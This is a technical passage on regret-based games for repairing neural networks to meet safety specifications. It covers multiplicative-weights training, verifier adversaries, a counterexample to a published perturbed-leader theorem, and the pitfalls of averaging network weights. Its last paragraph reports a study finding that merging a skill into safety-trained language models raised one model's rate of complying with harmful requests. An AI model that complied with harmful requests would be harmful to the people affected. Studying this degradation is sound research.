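Ben-Tal and colleagues handle the performance measure J with the same bisection as before. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan later pointed out that the bisection is unnecessary if the oracle can optimise. Suppose that in each round the oracle minimises J to within ε, subject to the constraint at the current input. This problem has fewer constraints than the robust problem, so J(θ_t) is at most the best robust value plus ε. If J is convex, the same bound holds for J at the average of the θ_t.

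Averaging matters much more here than when a verifier plays the adversary. Suppose θ and x both lie between −1 and 1 and the violation is g(θ, x) = θx, so only θ = 0 satisfies the specification. For ε = 0.2, the algorithm takes 100 rounds with a step of 0.2. Let x_1 = 0.5, and let the oracle return the θ with the lowest violation, which is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. The input moves to 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, then alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, while θ alternates between −1 and 1. Over 100 rounds, the average θ is −0.02, with a worst-case violation of 0.02. Every individual θ_t has a worst-case violation of 1, the largest possible, so keeping the best iterate fails here, although it is always safe against an optimal verifier.

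### Gradient steps for both players

The oracle solves a complete optimisation problem in every round. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan showed that a single gradient-type step per round is enough for the learner too, provided it has low regret. Each player uses only the other's previous move, since neither could begin if both had to wait for the other's current move.

Two regret bounds now replace the oracle's guarantee. For a single constraint, let A be the average of g(θ_t, x_t) over the rounds, R_θ the learner's regret per round and R_x the adversary's. By the argument used for the verifier game, no θ in K has a worst-case violation below A − R_θ. By the argument just given, the averaged parameters have a worst-case violation of at most A + R_x. If A is greater than R_θ, the specification is infeasible. Otherwise, the averaged parameters violate it by at most R_θ + R_x. Once the two regrets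 add up to ε, the user therefore either knows that the specification is infeasible or has parameters that violate it by at most ε.

Both regrets shrink like 1/√T, so the number of rounds is still of order 1/ε², but each round needs only gradients and projections. However, the user loses the chance to stop early when a full solver reports infeasibility, which can happen in any round. In Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's preliminary tests on robust portfolio problems, the methods with full solvers were faster on small problems and the first-order method was faster on larger ones.

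### Why one input at a time is not enough

Neither algorithm applies directly when the uncertain quantity is a network's input, because a network's violation is generally not concave in x. Two ReLU units are enough to make the guarantee fail. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the violation be max(x, −2x) − θ, where θ is an adjustable constant in the output. The oracle returns the smallest θ that removes the violation at the current input. An adversary that starts at x = 0.5 climbs to x = 1 and stays there. The oracle then returns θ = 1 in every round, so the average θ approaches 1. At x = −1, that average leaves a violation of 2 − 1 = 1. The adversary's regret therefore grows by about 1 per round, even though the violation is linear in θ and the oracle is exact.

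A better search for x would help in this example, but no deterministic rule for naming one input per round works in general. If the oracle can always make either of two inputs safe by making the other unsafe, it can protect whichever one the adversary names. The adversary's regret then grows linearly, as it does for the predictable learner that Hedge was meant to replace.

The remedy is to let the adversary choose a distribution. Take a finite list of m inputs x_1, …, x_m and let the adversary's move be a set of weights w(1), …, w(m) that are non-negative and add up to 1. The expected violation

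w(1)·g(θ, x_1) + … + w(m)·g(θ, x_m)

is linear in the weights however irregularly g depends on x, and a linear function is concave. The set of all weightings is convex. The assumptions about the adversary therefore hold for any network, and the oracle's job becomes training on a weighted data set. It can no longer satisfy the adversary by fixing one input at the expense of another, because both carry weight.

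The m entries can also be whole specifications. For an aircraft network with ten rules, the i-th loss would be the worst clipped violation of rule i over its region. Updating the rule weights then takes one verifier run per rule each round, and the oracle must minimise a weighted sum of worst cases, which is itself a robust training problem.

For a single rule over a box, the entries can be the points of a fine grid. At a spacing of 0.01, a bound on the grid extends to the whole box if 0.005·L is added, where L again limits how fast the violation changes with the input. The five-dimensional box described earlier then needs ten billion points. The logarithm in Hedge's regret bound is only 23, but the adversary has to evaluate the network at all ten billion points to update its weights. For an image with 784 pixels and two brightness levels per pixel, the logarithm is only 543, but no computer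 could store the weights.

### Multiplicative weights with an approximate trainer

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this game for oracles that are only approximately right. Let L_1, …, L_m be loss functions with values between 0 and 1, for example clipped violations at m inputs after rescaling. Let τ be the lowest worst-case loss of any single solution, which is the minimum over θ of the largest L_i(θ). Neither the losses nor the set of solutions has to be convex. An α-approximate oracle, where α ≥ 1, receives weights on the losses and returns a solution whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible.

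1. Give all m losses equal weight.
2. Call the oracle on the current weights to get θ_t.
3. Multiply each weight w(i) by exp(η L_i(θ_t)) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. After T rounds, return the mixture that draws one of θ_1, …, θ_T uniformly at random.

The update is Hedge with the sign reversed, because the adversary wants high losses. With η of order √(log m / T), the expected loss of the mixture satisfies, for every i,

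[L_i(θ_1) + … + L_i(θ_T)]/T ≤ ατ + √(2 log m / T).

The proof uses the oracle once and the regret bound once:

1. In round t, the solution that achieves τ has a loss of at most τ on every L_i, so its weighted loss is at most τ too. The lowest weighted loss is no higher.
2. The oracle's solution θ_t therefore has a weighted loss of at most ατ.
3. By the adversary's regret bound, the average of L_i(θ_t) over the rounds exceeds the average weighted loss by at most √(2 log m / T), whichever i one picks.
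4. Adding the two bounds gives the result.

A multiplicative error is an awkward measure for repair. If some network satisfies the specification on the whole list, the lowest weighted clipped violation is zero, and so is α times that value. Since all weights are positive, an α-approximate oracle would then have to return a network with no violation at any input on the list. The first call would finish the repair, and the game would be unnecessary.

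Chen and colleagues note that their results also hold for an additive error δ, in which case the bound becomes τ + δ + √(2 log m / T). The game thus turns a guarantee on the average loss into a guarantee at each input. For example, suppose an oracle gets within 0.01 of the lowest weighted loss on a list of 1,000 inputs, and some network satisfies them all. Under equal weights, the network it returns may fail completely on ten of the inputs and still have an average loss of 0.01. After about 1,400 rounds of reweighting, the expected loss of a network drawn at random from the mixture is at most 0.11 at every input.

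Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to infinitely many losses L(θ, w), where w ranges over a convex set and the adversary updates w by projected gradient ascent. The logarithm disappears from the bound, but L must be concave in w, so the extension does not cover an adversary that changes a network's input directly.

They also prove that the bound holds with τ replaced by τ*, the lowest worst-case expected loss of any mixture, which can be much smaller than τ. For example, if there are only two networks, and each satisfies a different one of two rules and breaks the other with a loss of 1, then each has a worst-case loss of 1, so τ = 1. An even mixture of the two has an expected loss of 1/2 on both rules. The difference τ − τ* is the duality gap. In the convex setting it is zero, because the averaged parameters do at least as well as the mixture. For networks, the game can converge to a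 value that no single network attains.

### From a mixture to one solution

If the losses are convex in θ, averaging the parameters turns the mixture into a single solution with the same guarantee. A weaker condition suffices if the user accepts an ensemble, a single deterministic predictor that combines the outputs of all T networks. Chen and colleagues require each loss to be convex in the prediction, and cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss all are. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the T losses. The ensemble therefore has a worst-case loss of at most ατ + √(2 log m / T), however non-convex the training problem was in the weights. (A rule that permits any one of several outputs is generally not convex in the scores, so the theorem doesn't cover it.)

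The ensemble usually lies outside the set of networks the user started with. It amounts to a wider network with an extra layer that averages T subnetworks. Chen and colleagues prove that one can't avoid such an enlargement in general: finding a single solution within 1/m of the best worst-case loss is NP-hard, even with an exact oracle and only m linear losses. (Their theorem as printed allows an error of k/m, where k is the number of items in a solution, but the proof supports 1/m.)

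The proof starts from set packing, the NP-hard problem of finding k sets in a given collection such that no two share an element. Chen and colleagues create one loss for each of the m elements in the sets and define a solution as any k items from a list. The list has one item for each set, which adds 2/m to the loss of every element in that set and 1/(km) to every other loss. It also has k decoy items for each element, each of which adds 1/k to that element's loss and nothing to the others.

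If k disjoint sets exist, choosing their items keeps every loss below 3/m, since no element receives 2/m twice. If no such sets exist, every solution has some loss of at least 4/m, because it contains either two overlapping sets or a decoy. Two overlapping sets each add 2/m to the loss of a shared element. A decoy adds 1/k, which exceeds 4/m in the hard instances, where k is below m/4. Any method that came within 1/m of the best worst-case loss could therefore be used to distinguish these cases and solve set packing.

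The training oracle's problem, by contrast, is easy. Given any weights, the oracle finds the element with the smallest weight and returns that element's k decoys. Their weighted loss is at most 1/m, and no other solution does better. During the game, the oracle goes through the elements, and the resulting mixture has an expected loss of about 1/m on each of them. Yet every solution in the mixture has a loss of 1 on one element, so finding an excellent mixture does not help to find a good single solution. The construction is a combinatorial puzzle, so it does not prove that repairing a particular network is hard, but it rules out a general method for turning good mixtures into good single solutions.

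### The test on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each test used a set of four versions of the images, the original and three corrupted ones, and the four losses were the cross-entropy losses on these versions. The corruptions changed what lies behind the digit in the background set, shrank the digit by 25% along one or both axes in the shrink set, and added random noise in the pixel set. The mixed set took one corruption from each of the other sets. The oracle trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units for 500 steps on batches of 100 images, and the game ran for T = 50 rounds.

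They built the oracle in two ways. The sampling version corrupted each image once, choosing the corruption at random according to the adversary's weights. The combined version used all four copies of each image and weighted their losses. For comparison, they ran the sampling version with the weights fixed at 1/4. The table gives the loss on the worst of the four versions, averaged over ten runs. The three middle columns show the average loss of the 50 networks, which is the expected loss of the mixture.

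| Corruption set | Sampling, equal weights | Sampling, learned weights | Combined, learned weights | Ensemble from the combined version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 2.06 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 0.34 |
| Shrink | 1.74 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| Pixel | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 0.33 |

Learning the weights helps a lot when the corruptions differ in difficulty, as in the background set, and hardly at all for pixel noise. The largest improvement comes from averaging the predictions. An individual network does poorly on its worst corruption, with a loss of about 1.3, compared with 2.30 for guessing all ten digits with equal probability. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, and averaging over 50 networks probably softens many of them. The published tables give no ensemble loss for the networks trained with equal weights, so they don't show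 how much of the drop from 1.31 to 0.34 depends on the game.

The weights settled on the same distribution in repeated runs. Chen and colleagues also tried a step proportional to T^(−0.1) instead of T^(−0.5), which is almost five times as large at T = 50. The weights then settled sooner and the individual losses were lower.

The experiment tests four losses, each an average over a data set. It provides little evidence about specifications that must hold at every input in a region, where the list of losses would be enormous and a single failure would violate the specification.

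### What a real trainer guarantees

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for neural network training. They assume that stochastic gradient descent comes within a factor α of the lowest weighted loss, but don't prove this or estimate α. Their other application, choosing a few people in a social network to spread a message to as many others as possible, does have a proven factor. A simple greedy oracle always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value.

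For a network, the user can still measure how well the mixture does on the list. The weight updates already require L_i(θ_t) for every i and t, and averaging them over t gives the mixture's expected loss on each L_i. Not knowing α only prevents the user from telling how much better another mixture could be.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) applies the same kind of algorithm to finding a change to a person's data that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one under several competing models. The oracle proposes a change, and multiplicative weights shift towards the models with high loss on it. For non-convex problems, the convergence theorem explicitly requires the oracle's error relative to the global optimum to be controlled, for example through an optimisation certificate. Gradient training of a network does not provide such a certificate.

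Without an oracle, provable guarantees become weaker. In *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, Zhang, Xu and So (2026) analyse games in which the learner's side may be non-convex and the adversary's side is concave, as it is for weights on a list. Their method uses at most three gradient evaluations per iteration, and their examples include a small MNIST network trained against weights over ten groups of images. The method needs on the order of ε^(−5/2) gradient evaluations to reach an approximately stationary point, where the first-order conditions for an optimum nearly hold for both players, and on the order of ε^(−3) under a stricter criterion based on the worst-case loss alone. They prove that no method in a broad class of first-order methods has a better dependence on ε. But a stationary point can be far from the best one, and a network that ends up there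 may violate the specification badly. The analysis also assumes that gradients change smoothly, which ReLU networks don't satisfy.

### Reweighting games on larger networks

Recent work applies the idea to much larger models, with training steps in place of full oracle calls. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers to train language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and a multiplicative-weights adversary increased the influence of groups with a high average loss. The share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts was 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% higher, in relative terms, for the three sizes than after the same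 training with uniform weights.

This supports reweighting as a training technique but only loosely tests the theory. Panaganti and colleagues keep one final model instead of a mixture, the groups change while the model learns, and their no-regret guarantee covers only a convex, bounded setting. The reported gains are also in overall success, whereas the theorem bounds the loss on the worst group.

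Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned image classifiers against 21 types of attack, including blur, fog and small pixel changes, using one type per training step to save computation. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a classifier on several attack types in turn for three epochs each and recorded how accuracy under every type changed. The changes added up to −0.355, so accuracy fell overall, which they took as a reason not to choose attacks by highest loss. Their method instead favours attack types whose recent use reduced the losses, both on that type and on the others, and adds a bonus for types it has rarely tried. They report better overall robustness than with random choice, and they prove convergence under strong convexity.

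By contrast, if one type conflicts with the rest and its loss can't fall, an adversary that maximises loss keeps increasing that type's weight, and training serves it at the expense of the others. This is the right priority for a safety specification, since every rule has to hold. The weights can also be used to identify which rules conflict, because they concentrate on those rules.

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) suggests another use for the final weights. It runs a no-regret algorithm to find the mixture of data sources that is hardest for a combination of expert models. When running all the experts would be too slow, it proposes training a single new model on that mixture instead of weighting the sources equally or by size. In repair, this would mean replacing the T networks with one network, trained afterwards on the adversary's average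 weights. That works if the loss is strictly convex in the parameters, because the best response to the hardest weighting is then unique and is also the best solution in the worst case. Without strict convexity, it can fail completely. In the example with violation θx, the adversary's average input is close to 0. At exactly 0, every θ has zero violation, so training there may return θ = 1, which has the largest possible worst-case violation.

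## When the verifier sees the network before it answers

Chen and colleagues' oracle trains a network on a whole weighting over inputs. Training on a single input drawn from that weighting would take less computation, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A similar failure occurs when a learner draws a network at random and a verifier then examines that network. In both cases, one player randomises and the other moves after seeing the draw.

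### Anticipating and non-anticipating adversaries

Pokutta and Xu make this difference precise in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*. In each round, the learner's move may depend on everything that happened before and on a fresh random draw. The opponent's responses are non-anticipating if they may depend on all earlier draws but are independent of the current one, and anticipating if they may depend on the current draw too. A weak learner has low regret, with high probability, against every non-anticipating sequence of responses, while a strong learner also has low regret against anticipating ones.

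A non-anticipating opponent can still be strong. It may know the learner's algorithm and the whole history, and so the exact probability of every possible next move. In rock-paper-scissors, it may know that you choose each hand with probability 1/3, but only an anticipating opponent sees your hand before choosing its own. The online learning literature calls this kind of non-anticipating opponent an "adaptive adversary", so it is easy to mistake a theorem about one for a guarantee against anticipating opponents.

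The two kinds of opponent are equivalent for a deterministic learner, which is why gradient descent is a strong learner. Multiplicative weights is weak if it draws one option according to the weights. If it outputs the weighted average of its options' predictions instead, it makes no random draw, and it is strong when the loss is convex in the prediction.

A verifier that runs on the current network θ_t is always an anticipating adversary, because θ_t already contains the learner's random draw. This is true however good the verifier is, since early-exit verifiers and falsifiers also run on the current network. Regret bounds for learners that need randomness therefore do not carry over to the repair loop.

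### A flawed guarantee for the perturbed leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader also stabilises follow-the-leader, by adding random noise to the total of past losses before minimising it, so that one new loss rarely changes the minimiser by much. In the paper that introduced the gradient-ascent adversary, Ben-Tal and colleagues also had the adversary use this rule, for sets X that need not be convex. It requires a violation that is linear in the input, g(θ, x) = a(θ)·x + b(θ), and an oracle that can approximately maximise any linear function over X. Some nonlinear violations can be rewritten in this form. For robust quadratic programs, they treat products of pairs of input coordinates as extra coordinates, which makes the quadratic violation linear over a larger, non-convex set.

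1. Draw a noise vector p_t, with each coordinate uniform between 0 and a bound of order √T.
2. Choose the x_t in X that maximises [a(θ_1) + … + a(θ_{t−1}) + p_t]·x.
3. Continue as in the gradient-ascent algorithm: stop if the training oracle finds no θ that works at x_t, and otherwise keep its answer θ_t for the final average.

Their theorem states that with high probability the average violates the specification by at most 4ε at every x, after a number of rounds that grows like 1/ε². Pokutta and Xu showed that the theorem is false. It is Theorem 4 in the 2014 preprint, and Pokutta and Xu cite it as Theorem 2 of the version published in *Operations Research* in 2015.

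Their counterexample has two-dimensional inputs and parameters. X is the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1), and K is the triangle with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). The score x·θ must be at least 1 for every x in X, so the violation is 1 − x·θ. No θ can satisfy this, because its scores at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are negatives of each other, so one of them is at most zero. Since the violation is linear, the adversary always picks a corner of X. Suppose the oracle returns the θ with the highest score at that corner.

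| Input drawn | Oracle's answer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 3 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Every round passes the test, so the algorithm never reports infeasibility. If a share λ of the answers is (−2, −1), the average answer is (−2λ, 1 − 2λ), which scores 4λ − 1 at (−1, −1) and 1 − 6λ at (2, 1). The lower of these scores is at most −1/5, with equality only at λ = 1/5. The algorithm therefore certifies an impossible specification as nearly satisfied, and the solution it returns is worse than (0, 0), which scores 0 everywhere.

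Play settles around λ = 1/5. When λ is above 1/5, (2, 1) is the more damaging input and the adversary tends to draw it, which lowers λ. When λ is below 1/5, the adversary tends to draw (−1, −1). Over a long run, the score is 1 in about four fifths of the rounds and 3 in the rest, so it averages about 1.4. Always playing (2, 1) would have averaged about −0.2 against the same answers. The adversary's regret is therefore about 1.6 per round, even though its rule has a proven regret bound.

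### The step that fails

Ben-Tal and colleagues noticed that the networks the adversary faces depend on its own noise, and they tried to allow for this. They begin their proof by correctly observing that the distribution from which the adversary draws x_t depends only on the networks of earlier rounds. The regret bound therefore holds for any sequence of networks, provided each θ_t is scored against a fresh, independent draw from that distribution.

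The proof then replaces the fresh draw with the actual x_t, using Azuma's inequality, which bounds a sum of random terms when each has an expected value of zero given the past. Here, each term is the difference between the actual score and the expected score against a fresh draw. The terms would meet this condition if θ_t did not depend on the noise of round t, but it does, because θ_t is the oracle's answer to x_t.

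In the example, a fresh draw is (2, 1) with probability about 0.8 and (−1, −1) with probability about 0.2. The answer (0, 1) has an expected score of 0.6 against this draw, and the answer (−2, −1) has an expected score of −3.4. Weighted by how often the oracle gives each answer, these average −0.2, which matches the regret bound exactly. The actual average is 1.4, so the whole error of 1.6 comes from replacing the network the oracle saw with a fresh draw.

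One repair is for the training oracle to respond to the distribution instead of the draw, as it does in Chen and colleagues' algorithm. In the example, the score is linear, so the distribution is equivalent to its mean, (1.4, 0.6). No θ in K scores above 0.6 there, so the oracle correctly reports infeasibility. Another repair is to use a deterministic adversary such as gradient ascent, which has low regret whatever the oracle does. If the oracle passed the test in every round, the averaged solution would be nearly feasible, which is impossible in this example.

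Pokutta and Xu propose another fix, in which both players use only past moves, as in Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's game. Neither player sees the other's current move before choosing, so weak learners suffice for both, and the same bound by the sum of the two regrets holds if g is convex in θ. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of X or of g as a function of x, except that some algorithm can choose inputs with low regret.

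### A limit on every learner that plays single networks

A learner that proposes one network per round against an optimal verifier has regret of at least T(τ − v) after T rounds, whatever algorithm it uses. Here τ is, as before, the worst-case violation of the best single network, and v (τ* above) is that of the best mixture.

1. The verifier returns the worst input for θ_t, so the loss in round t is the worst-case violation of θ_t, which is at least τ. The total loss is at least Tτ.
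2. Take the best mixture and draw one network from it. Its expected violation at each of x_1, …, x_T is at most v, so its expected total over these inputs is at most Tv.
3. At least one network in the mixture does no worse than this average, so the best fixed choice in hindsight has a total of at most Tv.

The argument holds even if the learner can randomise, knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computation. Suppose τ = 1 and v = 1/2, and each of the earlier two networks, which break different rules, fails at a single input. Whichever network the learner draws, the verifier returns the input on which that network fails, so the loss is 1 every round. The better of the two fixed networks fails on at most half of the returned inputs. After 10,000 rounds the regret is therefore at least 5,000, while the regret bound for multiplicative weights against a non-anticipating opponent is about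 167.

In the convex setting the duality gap τ − v is zero and the barrier disappears, so the deterministic repair above worked there, but it does not work for networks in general. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove that no deterministic algorithm can have vanishing average regret on non-convex losses. In a version of their construction, the learner picks a number θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is a tent of height 1/2 centred on θ that falls to zero at a distance of 1/2. The learner's loss is always 1/2. The losses at −1/2 and 1/2 never sum to more than 1/2 in a round, so one of these points has an average loss of at most 1/4, and the learner's average regret is at least 1/4.

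This is an instance of the same limit, with τ = 1/2 and v at most 1/4. An opponent who knows a deterministic algorithm can compute where to put the tent. Drawing the network at random hides this location from a non-anticipating opponent, but not from a verifier that sees the drawn network before it answers.

Pokutta and Xu include a theorem for non-convex problems in which a strong learner picks the networks, an optimal opponent answers each one, and the output is the mixture of those networks. The proof is sound, but the theorem assumes that a strong learner exists, and none exists when there is a duality gap.

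The verifier can avoid the problem by examining the learner's distribution over networks instead of the network drawn from it. It would then return the input with the highest expected violation under that distribution. Low regret against these inputs gives a mixture whose worst-case expected violation exceeds v by at most regret/T. However, the user gets a mixture instead of a single network, and the verifier has to analyze many networks at once.

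### When some network satisfies the specification

With clipped violation, the duality gap is zero whenever some network of the chosen architecture satisfies the specification. That network has zero clipped violation at every input, so τ = 0, and v = 0 too because clipped violation is never negative. More generally, v lies between 0 and τ, so if some network is ε-feasible, the gap is at most ε.

Clipping matters here. Suppose there are three networks and two inputs, with the following unclipped violations.

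| Network | Input 1 | Input 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

C satisfies the specification and is the best single network. An even mixture of A and B gives a forbidden output half of the time at each input, but its expected violation is −0.4 at both, so the gap is 0.4 and the mixture looks better than C. Clipping raises the mixture's expected violation to 0.1 and leaves C's at 0, so C is then the better choice.

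A satisfying network often exists. Boetius and colleagues repaired ACAS Xu networks by changing only the parameters, so some choice of parameters satisfies the distant-intruder requirement. However, a limit on lost performance can bring the gap back. If the only safe network performs badly and K contains only parameters with J(θ) below some threshold, the search may be left with two networks that fail on different inputs, as in the earlier example.

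When K contains a safe network, mixing is unnecessary in principle and the lower bound on regret becomes zero. A learner with unlimited computing power could find that network before the game and play it in every round. Real learners have limited computing power, and Chen and colleagues' hardness result shows that having a good mixture does not necessarily help them find it.

The verifier may contribute very little. Suppose there are a million networks, of which one is safe and each of the others fails only at an input of its own, with a clipped violation of 1. Whichever unsafe network the learner proposes, the verifier returns the input where only that network fails, so retraining on the list of counterexamples rules out one network per round. If the safe network is equally likely to be anywhere in the search order, the learner needs about half a million rounds on average. The logarithmic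 bound for multiplicative weights does not apply because the verifier sees the network before choosing a counterexample. Real networks share structure, so one counterexample usually rules out many of them at once, but the reduction does not guarantee this.

### Low regret for non-convex losses

If the opponent does not anticipate the learner's choice, low regret is possible even for non-convex losses, given an oracle that can minimise them. But Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that an oracle for the plain sum of past losses is not enough in general. According to the summary in *From Non-Convex to Strongly Convex* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2026), when the number of options is exponential in the dimension d, no algorithm that uses such an oracle and polynomial extra computation can guarantee regret that is polynomial in d and sublinear in T.

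In *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018) get around this barrier by changing the oracle slightly, so that it minimises the sum of past losses minus a random linear term, σ·θ, where each coordinate of σ has an exponential distribution. For a network, this adds a constant vector to the training gradient. They also explain why the penalty θ², which stabilises the leader for convex losses, fails here. A single ReLU unit that computes max(0, θx) outputs 0 for every θ of the wrong sign, so points near zero are no better as a compromise than points far away.

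It is easiest to see why noise works with one parameter in an interval of length D and losses of slope at most G. We compare the minimiser before and after adding one new loss, with σ held fixed.

1. The new loss can pull the minimiser with a slope of at most G. Raising σ by slightly more than G outweighs any such pull, so both minimisers then lie at least as far to the right as either did before.
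2. As σ grows, the two minimisers therefore climb through the interval together, and neither lags by more than about G in σ. The area between their graphs is at most DG.
3. If σ has mean M, its density is at most 1/M, so the expected distance between the two minimisers is at most DG/M.
4. A learner who knew the next loss in advance and played the later minimiser would have a regret of at most DM, the cost of the noise. Playing the earlier one adds at most G times the distance in each round.

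The expected regret is at most DM + TDG²/M, which is 2DG√T when M = G√T. This is only twice the bound for gradient descent on convex losses, and the proof doesn't require convexity. It does require the noise to be hidden from the verifier, because a verifier that sees the perturbed minimiser can choose a loss that is high at exactly that point.

With d parameters, Agarwal and colleagues obtained regret of order T^(2/3) times a polynomial in d. Suggala and Netrapalli improved the dependence on T to the optimal √T, with a factor of d^(3/2). For a network with 10,000 parameters that factor is a million, so even with D and the slope equal to 1, the bound on regret per round stays above 1 for about 10^12 rounds. Their theorem also allows an approximate oracle, but the error has to shrink as T grows. They justify the oracle by noting that gradient training seems to find near-optimal networks in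 practice, but this observation is about training in general and doesn't guarantee the same for lists of counterexamples.

Both papers assume that the two players move simultaneously. Charikar and colleagues assume this too, and they adapt the amount of noise to the curvature of the losses, so that regret grows only like log T when the sum of losses curves upwards strongly enough. In a repair problem, a penalty on the distance from the original parameters adds such curvature. But the violation of a ReLU network generally has downward kinks as a function of the weights, and a quadratic penalty cannot make those convex, so the faster rate is unlikely to apply.

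Other recent results weaken the opponent further. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, reach regret of order √(T log N), up to logarithmic factors, with N classifiers and one oracle call per round. An adversary may choose the losses, but the inputs must be independent samples from a fixed distribution. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) allows the input distribution to change as long as it stays smooth, meaning it never concentrates too much probability on a small region. An optimal verifier violates this condition because it puts all the probability on one point.

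Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, note that Hazan and Koren's result also rules out oracle-efficient algorithms for finding equilibria of arbitrary zero-sum games. The 2026 paper's algorithm works for games whose payoff depends on each player's strategy only through one number per random sample, and is convex in one player's number and concave in the other's. A verifier's search for the worst input in a box does not have this form.

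### What the perturbed leader asks of a verifier

The adversary is a more natural place for the perturbed leader than the network. With the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, d^(3/2) is only about 11. The adversary's query in round t is to find the x in X that maximises

g(θ_1, x) + … + g(θ_{t−1}, x) + σ·x.

This is one verification problem over all past networks, which run side by side on the same input before a final layer adds their violations and the noise. A tool that bounds arbitrary network outputs can in principle handle this, and clipping each violation adds only one ReLU unit per network. But the problem grows with every round. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so after 100 rounds the query includes 30,000 of them.

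An early-exit verifier stops when it finds a counterexample, so it cannot answer such a query, which requires an accurate global maximum. Suggala and Netrapalli's bound on the regret per round includes the oracle's error on the whole sum, without dividing it by the number of rounds. To keep this term below 0.1 after 1,000 rounds, the verifier has to maximise a sum of 1,000 violations to within about 0.1, or 0.0001 per network.

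Even if each past network is easy to verify, their sum may not be. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (2026) proves that sums of functions that are individually easy to minimise can encode general smooth non-convex minimisation. The result does not concern ReLU verification, but it means we cannot assume on general grounds that a sum of networks can be verified quickly because each network can.

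If the training oracle trains only on the single input that the perturbed leader returned, it anticipates the verifier's random draw, and the counterexample above applies. The user can instead repeat the query with many noise vectors and train on all the answers, but this multiplies the verifier's work in each round. Alternatively, the network can also use follow-the-perturbed-leader, as in the game analysed by Agarwal and colleagues. Both players then use only past moves, and the output is a network drawn uniformly from all rounds. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the resulting mixture has a worst-case expected violation of at most v + 2ε.

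If the violation is clipped and K contains a satisfying network, v is zero, so the expected violation is at most 2ε at every input. But every network in the mixture may still be unsafe. In the example with a million networks, a uniform mixture of the 999,999 unsafe ones has an expected clipped violation of about one millionth at each input.

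## Averaging weights, averaging outputs and voting

Both games can leave the user with T networks instead of one safe network. A user who wants a deterministic predictor has to combine them by averaging their weights, averaging their output scores, or taking a vote. Averaging weights or scores can turn safe networks into an unsafe predictor. Voting cannot do this when the rule only restricts which advisory the aircraft gets, because no safe network outputs a forbidden advisory. Averaging scores or voting can also turn unsafe networks into a safe predictor.

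### Averaging the weights

A weight average has the original architecture and takes no longer to run than one network. Its guarantee requires the violation to be convex in the parameters, as it can be when repair changes only the last layer. With a hidden layer in play, the average can fail completely. Consider a network with two hidden units,

f(x) = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx),

whose output must be at least |x|/2 for every x between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and b = −1 the network outputs |x|, which is safe. With a = −1 and b = 1 the two units have swapped places and the network still outputs |x|. The averaged weights are a = b = 0, and that network outputs 0 everywhere. At x = 1, each original network has a margin of 1/2 and their average has a violation of 1/2.

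Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 units, so about 10^387 orderings of its units give the same function. Nothing makes two training runs from different random starts arrive at matching orderings.

Matching up the units before averaging does not solve the problem, because units can also differ in scale. For example, suppose the network b·max(0, ax) takes inputs between 0 and 1 and its output must not exceed 2. The weights a = 4, b = 1/4 and the weights a = 1/4, b = 4 both give the output x, which is within the limit. Their average has a = b = 2.125 and outputs about 4.5x, which exceeds the limit at x = 1.

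Networks from a single run of gradient steps are less exposed to this, since they all lie on one path through parameter space. *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) notes that averaging models that share part of their training path usually loses little accuracy, and that nobody has a clear explanation of why. But high accuracy on typical inputs doesn't guarantee that the average meets a specification, which must hold even for the worst input. If the worst-case violation changes by at most G per unit of distance in the parameters, the average is provably safe when it lies within γ/G of a network with a verified margin γ. However, a user who has such a network could use it instead of the average.

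Recent experiments on weight averaging mostly concern language models, where the practice is called merging. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, added a skill to safety-trained models by moving their weights part of the way towards those of a fine-tuned copy. They made 120 merged models from three base models, using four merging methods, and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. On fixed test prompts, merging in a mathematics skill raised this rate for Mistral, which started at 0.48, but not for Qwen or Llama, which started at 0.20 and 0.17.

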